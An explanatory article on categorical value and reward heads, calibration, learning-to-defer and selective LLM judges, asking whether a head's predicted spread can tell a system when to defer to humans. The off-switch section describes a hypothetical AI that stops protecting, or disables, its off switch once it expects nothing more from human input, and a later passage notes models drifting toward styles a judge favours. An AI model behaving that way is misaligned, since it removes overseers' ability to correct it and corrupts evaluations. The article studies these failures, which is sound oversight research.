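# Categorical value and reward heads as uncertainty signals for deferral and oversight

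## What are categorical value and reward heads?

A categorical head is an output layer of a neural network that predicts a number by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of possible values. The more usual scalar head outputs the number directly. Categorical heads are common in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They also appear in some of the models that developers train to score a chatbot's answers. The width of the predicted distribution might show how uncertain the prediction is, without any extra machinery, and so help decide when to hand a decision to a human. Whether it does depends on what the distribution describes.

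The *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects from some point onward, usually with a discount on later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a robot that earns nothing for two steps and 10 points on the third has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The *value* of a situation is the average return from it. If the robot earns the 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise, the value is 4.05, even though its return is always either 8.1 or 0.

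A *critic*, or value head, estimates value. If a language model is trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial solution is the probability that its final answer will be correct. If the critic estimates that probability at 0.6, the advantage, which is the reward minus the estimate, is 0.4 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training reinforces or discourages the steps according to the advantage.

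A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score the quality of a response. Its output layer is the reward head. The model might give 2.0 to a summary that covers an article's main point and 0.9 to one that misses it.

### From one number to a distribution

A scalar critic multiplies the network's last internal representation of the input by a set of learned weights and adds a constant, which yields one number. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of categorical critics for language models, swaps out only this layer and its training loss. The new layer produces one number $\ell_i$, a logit, for each bin. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, and the mean of the distribution takes the place of the old scalar:

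$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad V = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the value at the centre of bin $i$.

A head that predicts the score in a game worth 0 to 4 points could have one bin for each score. If the logits are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are about 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.2×1 + 0.4×2 + 0.2×3 + 0.1×4 = 2. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.1×4 + 0.2×1 + 0.2×1 + 0.1×4 = 1.2. The entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is 1.47, close to the maximum of 1.61 that five equally likely bins would give.

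The table sets this prediction beside another with the same mean.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central peak | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.47 |
| Win or lose | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.11 |

A scalar head would output 2 in both cases. Variance is higher for the win-or-lose case, but entropy is higher for the single peak, because entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is distributed among the bins, not on how far apart they are. Using spread as a measure of uncertainty therefore requires choosing between them, even before testing whether either tracks error.

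To train the head, developers build a target distribution over the same bins. For example, a target value of 3.7 can become a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. They then minimise the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the head puts little probability on bins where the target puts a lot.

Bins are one of several ways to output a distribution. A categorical head fixes the values and learns their probabilities, while a quantile head fixes the probability levels and learns the values. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced quantile heads to deep reinforcement learning. They need no preset range. With five levels at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, a quantile head would describe the win-or-lose case as 0, 0, 2, 4, 4. A mean-variance head outputs only a mean and a variance, usually read as a bell curve. For the win-or-lose case these would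 be 2 and 3.6, so the curve would peak at a score that hardly ever happens.

### Why developers adopted categorical heads

Researchers studied return distributions long before deep learning, some with uncertainty or risk in mind. The categorical head came from later work on DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games with scalar values and a squared-error loss. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) replaced DQN's scalar values with distributions over 51 bins, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The resulting agent became known as C51. Over 57 games, its mean score was 701% of the human baseline, against 228% for DQN (the medians were 178% and 79%).

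C51 nonetheless chose actions using only the mean of each predicted distribution, apart from occasional random moves. Bellemare and colleagues left methods that act on the full distribution to future work. They called it surprising that learning a distribution helps an agent that only maximises expected return. Most of the reasons they suggested concern learning: steadier targets, a richer set of predictions to learn from, and a loss that is easy to minimise.

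Later systems used categorical heads for the same reason. MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of its game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave the Atari version 601 bins for both the value and the immediate reward, one for each whole number from −300 to 300. (The reward is points in the game, so the reward head is not a reward model in the human-judgement sense.) They found cross-entropy more stable than squared error when rewards and values vary in scale, but kept squared error for chess, Go and shogi. The network reduces each distribution to a single number before the planning search uses it.

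DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, also has categorical heads for both reward and return. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) spaced the bins exponentially so that one configuration could cover very small and very large scores. They decided against a bell curve for the critic because returns can have several peaks and differ by orders of magnitude between environments. Their stated purpose was to "stabilize and accelerate learning".

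Bins may help because they limit the gradient a large error can produce. Under squared error, the gradient at the network's output is proportional to the error, so an error of 100 points produces a gradient a hundred times as large as an error of 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on each logit is the difference between a predicted and a target probability, so its size never exceeds 1, however many points the prediction is off by. Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, proved a version of this bound for a simplified linear model and also measured smaller gradients in practice.

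*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the return distribution was close to incidental. They compared C51 with HL-Gauss, a method that spreads an ordinary scalar target over the neighbouring bins using a bell curve of preset width. HL-Gauss does not model how returns vary, yet it beat C51 across 60 Atari games, from which Farebrother and colleagues inferred that the cross-entropy loss is perhaps the more important ingredient. When they kept the softmax layer but went back to squared error, the gain disappeared. On a simulated robot-manipulation task, HL-Gauss reached a peak 67% above the squared-error baseline.

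Using bins doesn't always improve performance, though. In the same Atari experiments, the two-bin encoding (for example, 0.3 on one bin and 0.7 on the next) did worse than squared error when agents learned from their own play. When Farebrother and colleagues turned off the random repetition of actions that makes Atari unpredictable, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about the same.

*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the technique as widely adopted. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a 201-bin critic on the observed outcomes of robots folding laundry and making espresso, then used its mean to judge which actions had helped. *Value as Memory* (2026), also on robots, computes its advantages from the mean too. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), on robots that learn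 from demonstrations containing retries, gives "stability and reliability" as the reason for using bins. In *Start Classifying*, a categorical critic raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five competition-mathematics benchmarks from 15.88 to 18.74. The paper states that the part of the system that chooses words never receives the variance.

This success is therefore evidence only about the means of the predicted distributions. Very different distributions can have the same mean, as the table above shows. A wrong width does not directly hurt an agent that acts only on the mean, so the builders had little reason to check it.

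### How a reward model learns from choices

Most reward models have a scalar head. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. People are poor at giving consistent absolute scores to use as training targets, so developers usually show annotators two responses and ask which is better.

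The Bradley-Terry model links such choices to scores. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents, each item has a hidden positive strength, and an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If the score $r$ is the logarithm of the strength, the rule becomes

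$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The two summaries' scores, 2.0 and 0.9, differ by 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is 0.75. Training minimises $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the annotator picks the higher-scoring summary, the loss is 0.29. If the annotator picks the other, the loss is 1.39, and the update pushes the two scores toward each other.

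The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same 75%, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading its scores as absolute measurements.

The formula also simplifies how people choose by implying that annotators almost never err when one response is far better. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on human choices between short clips of behaviour, added a constant chance of human error for this reason. Two reasonable annotators may also disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and no error rate fixes this. A prediction of 50% can mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, that annotators have strong and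 opposite views, or that the model lacks the information to predict a preference. A scalar head gives the same zero gap in all three cases.

A categorical reward head can represent some of the difference. For example, it might put probabilities on ratings from 1 to 5, so that a response that divides opinion gets weight at both ends. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of such models. If each response's score is random, there is some probability that the first score exceeds the second. The formula above gives this probability when the difference between the scores follows a logistic curve (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than a normal curve) with the same width for every pair. A head that predicts distributions lets that width vary from case to case.

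### Two kinds of uncertainty

A sensible forecast can give two coins the same 50% chance of heads for different reasons. One coin has come up heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. The other is visibly bent, but nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. The uncertainty about the first coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from real variation in outcomes, and more tosses would not reduce it. Much of the uncertainty about the bent coin is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from what the forecaster has not learned. A few hundred tosses would remove most of that epistemic uncertainty.

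The win-or-lose prediction in the table has the same ambiguity. It would be correct for a position the agent has played thousands of times if hidden dice decide the game. A network could also produce it for a position unlike anything in its training. For a reward model, disagreement among annotators is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and having little training data on the subject is a source of epistemic uncertainty.

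Bellemare and colleagues defined the return distribution as the "intrinsic randomness" of the agent's interactions with its environment, and explicitly distinguished it from uncertainty about the environment. This definition describes the true distribution, and a learned approximation can be wrong in ways it does not cover.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on what the model can observe. In Pong, Bellemare and colleagues found that C51 predicted two separate peaks, because the exact moment of a reward depends on memory registers that the screen does not show. The program is deterministic, and an agent with access to the registers would have no uncertainty about the timing. But C51 sees only the screen, so more play would never remove its uncertainty, which therefore counts as aleatoric.

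### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate senses. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the cases with a predicted chance of 70%, about 70% should turn out true. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its actual success rate:

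$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ cases. The Brier score is the average of $(p - y)^2$, with $y$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better for both. On partial solutions to competition problems, *Start Classifying* found the categorical critic's Brier score 19.4% lower than the scalar critic's, and its ECE 18.4% lower. Those figures test the mean, read as a probability of success.

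We can test a whole distribution by checking how often outcomes fall inside its intervals. The single-peak prediction in the table puts 80% of its probability on scores from 1 to 3. If predictions like it are calibrated, the final score should fall in that range about eight times in ten.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5.

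A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not separate right picks from wrong ones. Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 70 of 100 pairs and attaches 70% confidence to every pick. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its picks have the same confidence. Suppose a second model is also right on 70 pairs, but attaches 99% confidence to each right pick and 98% to each wrong one. It is very overconfident, with a Brier score of about 0.29 and, if all its predictions are put in one confidence group, an ECE of about 0.29, yet its AUROC is 1. A human with time to check only 30 picks would find all 30 errors by checking the second model's least confident picks, but only about nine with the first model, where they would have to choose picks at random.

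## When should an uncertainty score lead to deferral?

Asking a human takes time or money, and the human can be wrong. A model should therefore defer only when its own expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 dollars, a review costs 5 dollars, and the reviewer errs 2% of the time. If the model's chance of error is $p$, letting it decide costs $100p$ dollars on average, while a review costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7 dollars, so the model should defer when $p$ is above 7%.

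### How the expert changes the rule

Chow studied the simplest version of this trade-off in 1970. If declining to answer has a fixed cost $c$, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the model should answer only when it is at least $1-c$ confident. With the numbers above, $c$ is 0.07 and the model needs 93% confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost with the errors of a particular expert, which vary from case to case. Let $m(x)$ and $e(x)$ be the chances that the model and the expert get case $x$ wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $c(x)$ the cost of asking. The best rule is to defer when

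$$L\,m(x) > L\,e(x) + c(x)$$

Suppose an error carries a loss of 100 and each review adds a loss of 5. The model has a 10% chance of error on each of two cases, while the reviewer errs 2% of the time on cases like the first and 8% of the time on cases like the second. Leaving either case to the model has an expected loss of 10, while review has an expected loss of 7 for the first case and 13 for the second. Only the first case should be deferred, although the model is equally uncertain about both. The same comparison applies whether the expert is a human, a teacher that an agent can ask for help, or a stronger judge to which a reward model sends hard comparisons.

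One way to apply the rule is to train a model as usual, estimate its confidence and the expert's, and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can waste a model's limited capacity. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups may fit neither. If it is trained to predict and defer jointly, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller.

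Their method adds a "defer" output beside the ordinary labels. Training rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" if the expert got that example right. Suppose the best label has a 60% chance of being correct and the expert is right 90% of the time. After ideal training, the network gives that label 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 and "defer" 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so it defers. Finite models may not reach this ideal. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that these early loss functions lack realizable consistency, which means that minimising the loss may not find a model that divides the work perfectly, even if one of the chosen type exists.

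An ordinary value or reward head has no "defer" output, and its training data contain no record of what the expert would have done. The spread of its predicted distribution can at best help estimate $m(x)$. The expert's error rate and the cost of asking have to come from elsewhere.

Deferral is also harder in sequences of decisions, because a choice that looks fine now can do harm later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares deferring to a clinician now with waiting one more step. The method samples many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment. For each model, it computes the average long-term outcome of both choices, allowing for later deferrals. It defers if deferring now gives the better outcome, after subtracting a penalty for deferral, in a large enough share of the samples. Random variation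 between patients averages out within each sampled model, so the decision depends on uncertainty about which model is right. A single predicted return distribution does not separate that uncertainty from random variation.

### Why a wide distribution is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between taking a short road and turning back. The road is worth 100 if its bridge is open and −80 if it is closed, and the robot assigns each a 50% chance. Turning back is worth 0. If the robot decides alone, it should take the road, which is worth 10 on average. A dispatcher who knows whether the bridge is open would send the robot ahead only if it is, for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Asking the dispatcher therefore adds 40 on average, or 35 if the review itself subtracts 5.

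Suppose the outcome depends not on the bridge but on a fair coin tossed after the robot has set off. The possible returns and their probabilities are the same, so an accurate value head would predict the same two peaks, with the same variance of 8,100. But the dispatcher can't foresee the toss and can only tell the robot to go, so asking just lowers the return by 5. A robot that defers when variance exceeds a threshold would ask in both cases or in neither.

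Deferral is useful when the expert has information that could change the decision, and separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty doesn't fully identify those cases. Suppose the bridge opens and closes at random, and the robot has crossed it thousands of times. The robot's uncertainty about the bridge today is then aleatoric, like C51's in Pong, but the dispatcher could resolve it by checking a camera. Conversely, the robot may have epistemic uncertainty about something the dispatcher doesn't know either, so deferring wouldn't help.

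### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the gain from deferring for a robot that wants to help a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Let $U$ be what the action is worth to the human, with switching off worth 0. A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. A robot that decides alone gets the better of $E[U]$ and 0. The gain from waiting is

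$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to it being negative. For the bridge, the gain is 50 − 10 = 40. For the coin, $U$ is the expected value of going given everything the dispatcher knows, which is certain to be 10, so the gain is 0 however noisy the return is.

Whether to defer depends on the mean of the robot's belief as well as its width. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean 10, the expected gain from asking the human is 0.8 for a standard deviation of 10, 4.0 for 20 and 11.5 for 40. If review lowers utility by 5, only the widest belief justifies asking. If the mean rises to 40 while the standard deviation stays at 20, the gain falls to 0.2, because the human would almost always approve.

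Human error reduces the gain further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. If the human's choice is independent of $U$, waiting is never better than the robot's own best option. A dispatcher who sometimes misreads the bridge can still be useful. With a review cost of 5, asking is worthwhile as long as the dispatcher is wrong less than 39% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot does.

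In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when the variance of its belief matched the uncertainty that the evidence justified. Extra variance strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. This is an argument for calibration, since overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct and too much uncertainty makes it keep asking about things it could have settled itself.

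The main objection is that the incentive can disappear. Suppose a robot studies people until it has learned everything their behaviour can teach it. It then expects no further information from the human's decision, so $\Delta$ falls to zero and it has no reason left to protect the off switch. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limit of their model, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, pressed the objection against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the game originated. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour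 and is unsure only which colour that is, so it has no reason to ask people about anything else.

Defenders reply that a robot that has really learned what people want will do it, so nothing is lost when it stops asking. They argue that the paperclip AI fails because its initial assumptions ruled out the truth, which would make any method of learning values fail. A participant in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about human goals matters only while there is information left to gain.

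The reply is sound within its limits, but the practical objection still stands. People want an off switch partly in case the designers' assumptions are wrong, and uncertainty within those assumptions does not protect against that. Learned heads have the same weakness, because a score can prompt the system to ask a human only where the head's prediction is uncertain.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

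| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which might crash the machine. Garber and colleagues also found cases where the assistant should defer less under the best policy when the human has more information. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss, which is a good reason to send the evidence along with the flag.

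### Choosing a threshold

The 7% rule requires a probability of error. The variance of a value head is not a probability, and even a score that looks like one may be badly calibrated. Developers can instead choose a threshold using held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

A risk-coverage curve plots *risk*, the model's error rate on the cases it decides itself, against *coverage*, the share of cases it decides rather than defers. Sorting held-out cases from most to least confident and computing the error rate at each possible cut-off gives the curve. The two reward models compared earlier were each right on 70 of 100 pairs. The one with equal confidence in every pick has a risk of 30% on average at any coverage. The other, which ranks all its right picks above its wrong ones, has a risk of 0% up to 70% coverage, 18% at 85% coverage and 30% at full coverage.

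If reviewers can handle a fixed share of cases, such as 5%, the developer can set the deferral threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty scores on held-out data. The scores must rank likely errors above likely correct outputs, but they don't need to be calibrated. Reviewers should get the cases where they would improve most on the model, which may not be the ones where the model is most likely to be wrong. If new cases are harder than the held-out ones, more than 5% will exceed the threshold and reviewers will fall behind.

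A limit on the error rate is harder to meet because error rates measured on held-out cases are noisy. If the model accepts 100 held-out cases and gets 5 wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper-Pearson method, which is standard for such counts, puts the true rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. With 25 errors in 500 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 7%. To be confident of staying under a limit, a developer should check that this bound, rather than the observed rate, is below the limit.

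### "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this idea to language models that judge which of two responses is better. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. Users set a target rate of agreement with human labels on the pairs the system judges, such as 85%, and an allowed chance of missing that target, such as 10%.

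The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step. At each step it computes an upper bound on the disagreement rate among accepted calibration cases, and it stops before the bound exceeds the limit. To estimate confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with a different set of example human preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On one benchmark this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, which is still only a modest ability to rank cases.

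The researchers tested the system on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, using 500 calibration cases and 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 judging every pair agreed with the human label about 78% of the time. The cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the 85% agreement target in 91.0% of runs and judged 63.2% of the pairs, with GPT-4 handling 17.5% of those. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate without the safety margin, it met the target in 54.4% of runs.

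The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair and found that an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on abstained pairs, compared with 90.2% on pairs the system judged. This suggests that the confidence score tracks real difficulty. It also means that sending an abstained pair to one human reviewer helps less than it seems to, because that reviewer is also more likely to disagree with the majority on such a pair.

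The guarantee covers agreement with a single label per pair, and on Chatbot Arena each label came from one person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when human raters disagree, comparing judges with one pooled label often makes the judges appear to match or surpass humans.

The method did less well in later tests by Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They used newer judges, again with an 85% target and an allowed failure rate of 10%. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, two versions of the cascade met the target in only 46.9% and 37.0% of runs. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that agreement rises with confidence, which they found does not always hold. That may not fully explain the result, because a test that stops at its first failure should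 remain valid and lose only coverage when agreement does not rise steadily with confidence. Their own trained confidence estimator raised the rates only to 51.6% and 42.8%. The error rate therefore still needs checking on real cases, even when a theorem supports the threshold.

Comparing more than two responses creates a further problem, because the judge has to divide its probability among all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold gave lower agreement with humans than a looser one. This measure is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 0.5 for a random one. For a 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, it rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. It fell to 0.02 when the system first narrowed the twenty to a shortlist and then either chose from it or abstained.

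### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods also use held-out cases to set thresholds, by ranking the prediction errors. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases with known absolute errors, and a new case comes from the same source. Its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. An interval that extends that far on either side of each new prediction will therefore contain the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model needs wider intervals.

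*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the approach to judges that can abstain. For a 10% error limit, the method adds 0.1 points for each correct accepted judgement in the calibration set and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one. It then picks the loosest threshold whose total is at least 1 point, which allows 9 errors in 100 accepted judgements. A Clopper-Pearson test at 95% confidence would allow only 4.

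The difference reflects SCOPE's weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, whereas *Trust or Escalate* guarantees that most individual calibration sets will give a safe threshold. In tests on three benchmarks, SCOPE's error rate was 9.7% to 9.9% for a 10% limit, and it accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler methods. SCOPE measures uncertainty by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities, so a judge that merely favours whichever response comes first gets a high uncertainty score.

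A conformal guarantee is also an average over cases. If 80% of the accepted cases are easy questions with a 5% error rate and the rest are hard ones with a 30% error rate, the overall error rate is 10%. The guarantee also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration and new cases could swap places without changing the statistics. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists ways this assumption can fail when judges rank language models: harder prompts, model families that were rare in the calibration set, and gradual change as developers release new models. Jung and colleagues tested one such shift by calibrating their cascade on answers from some chatbots and evaluating it on answers from others. It still met its targets more than 90% of the time.

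Calibration can break even when the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how a model's answers can change, perhaps becoming longer or shifting to a style the judge favours, so that a given score no longer corresponds to the same quality. Training a model against a judge or reward model can cause this change.

An unsure system can look for more evidence before it defers to a human. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges checked whether answers to factual questions were correct. An unsure judge searched the web and tried again, and abstained only if it remained unsure. With a 20% error limit, an 8-billion-parameter judge could decide 7% of cases from the NQ-Open benchmark without searching and 82% with it. Consulting the right source could therefore resolve much of its uncertainty. But for 14% to 29% of cases, the search results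 made the judge less sure. A stricter limit also removed most of the benefit. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the same judge with web search decided 74% of cases at the 20% limit and none at 5%.

Both this experiment and *Trust or Escalate* show that a score can select cases an automated judge handles well, but neither sent the remaining cases to human reviewers and measured the final decisions. The full deferral rule also depends on how well people judge those cases, which are likely to be harder for them too.

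## What does the spread of a categorical head measure?

The spread of a categorical head depends on its training targets. Two critics with the same network, bins and loss can assign a state the same value, even though one predicts an even chance of winning or losing and the other predicts a middling result with certainty. Anyone who wants to use a head's spread to decide when to defer therefore has to know how its training targets were produced.

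The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss. If the same input comes up many times in training with different target distributions, the prediction with the lowest total loss is the average of those targets. If the target is "all on 0" half the time and "all on 1" the other half, the best prediction is half on each. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, proved a version of this. An ideal head, with unlimited data and capacity, reproduces the distribution of its training targets, blurred by whatever smoothing the developers applied. Its variance has two parts:

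$$\text{variance of the head} = \text{variance of the targets' means} + \text{average variance within a target}$$

The first part depends on which quantity the developers chose as the target. The second comes from the way they encoded it in bins.

### Three ways to build a target

Let the bins sit at values $z_1, z_2, \dots$ with spacing $\Delta$, and let the target be a number $y$ between $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$. *Two-hot* encoding splits the probability between those two bins:

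$$q_i = \frac{z_{i+1}-y}{\Delta}, \qquad q_{i+1} = \frac{y-z_i}{\Delta}$$

The nearer bin gets more, and the mean of the target is exactly $y$.

HL-Gauss, which *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018) introduced, centres a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ on $y$ and gives each bin the area of the curve above it:

$$q_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i+\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i-\Delta/2-y}{\sigma}\right)$$

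Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and dividing each $q_i$ by their total makes them sum to 1. Farebrother and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.75 bin widths by default, which spreads the target over about six bins.

Both methods only encode a number. The number can be the return the agent later collected, or a *bootstrapped target*, $r + \gamma V(s')$, which adds the immediate reward $r$ to the model's discounted value estimate for the next state $s'$.

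C51 bootstraps from the whole predicted distribution at the next state. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set out the steps. The algorithm takes the probabilities $p_j(s')$ that the head gives to each bin at the next state. It moves each bin's value from $z_j$ to $r + \gamma z_j$, and clips any value that falls outside the range to the nearest end. The moved values rarely land on bins, so the algorithm then *projects* them back by splitting each one between its neighbours, just as two-hot encoding does. If $h_i(y)$ is the two-hot weight of a value $y$ on bin $i$, the target is

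$$q_i = \sum_j p_j(s')\, h_i(r + \gamma z_j)$$

### A coin toss one step away

Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward. At B, the episode ends with a reward of either 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5. There is no discounting, and the bins are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Both states have a value of 0.5.

If the target at A is the final outcome, it is 0 on half the visits and 1 on the other half. The ideal head puts half its probability on each value, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

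If the target is a bootstrapped scalar, the head at B trains on the rewards themselves, because the episode ends there, and it learns to put half its probability on each outcome of the coin flip. But A's target is only the mean of B's prediction, which is 0.5 on every visit, however the coin lands afterwards. The head at A therefore puts all its probability on the bin at 0.5.

C51's backup passes on the two halves instead of their mean. The reward is 0 and the discount factor is 1, so the values stay at 0 and 1, and A gets the same distribution as B.

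| Target at A | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome, two-hot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bootstrapped scalar, two-hot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C51 backup | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule that defers when the standard deviation exceeds 0.3 would always defer at A with the first and third heads and never with the second, even though all three heads would be working as designed.

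The second head isn't useless, but it measures something narrower. The variance of the return $G$ from a state $s$ breaks up as

$$\text{Var}\,G(s) = \text{Var}\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr) + \gamma^2\, E\bigl[\text{Var}\,G(s')\bigr]$$

and a head with one-step bootstrapped scalar targets learns only the first term, which is how much the next step will move the value estimate. The spread is therefore 0.5 at B, where the toss comes next, and 0 at A, although the outcome is equally open at both. An overseer who needs a warning some way ahead would not get one.

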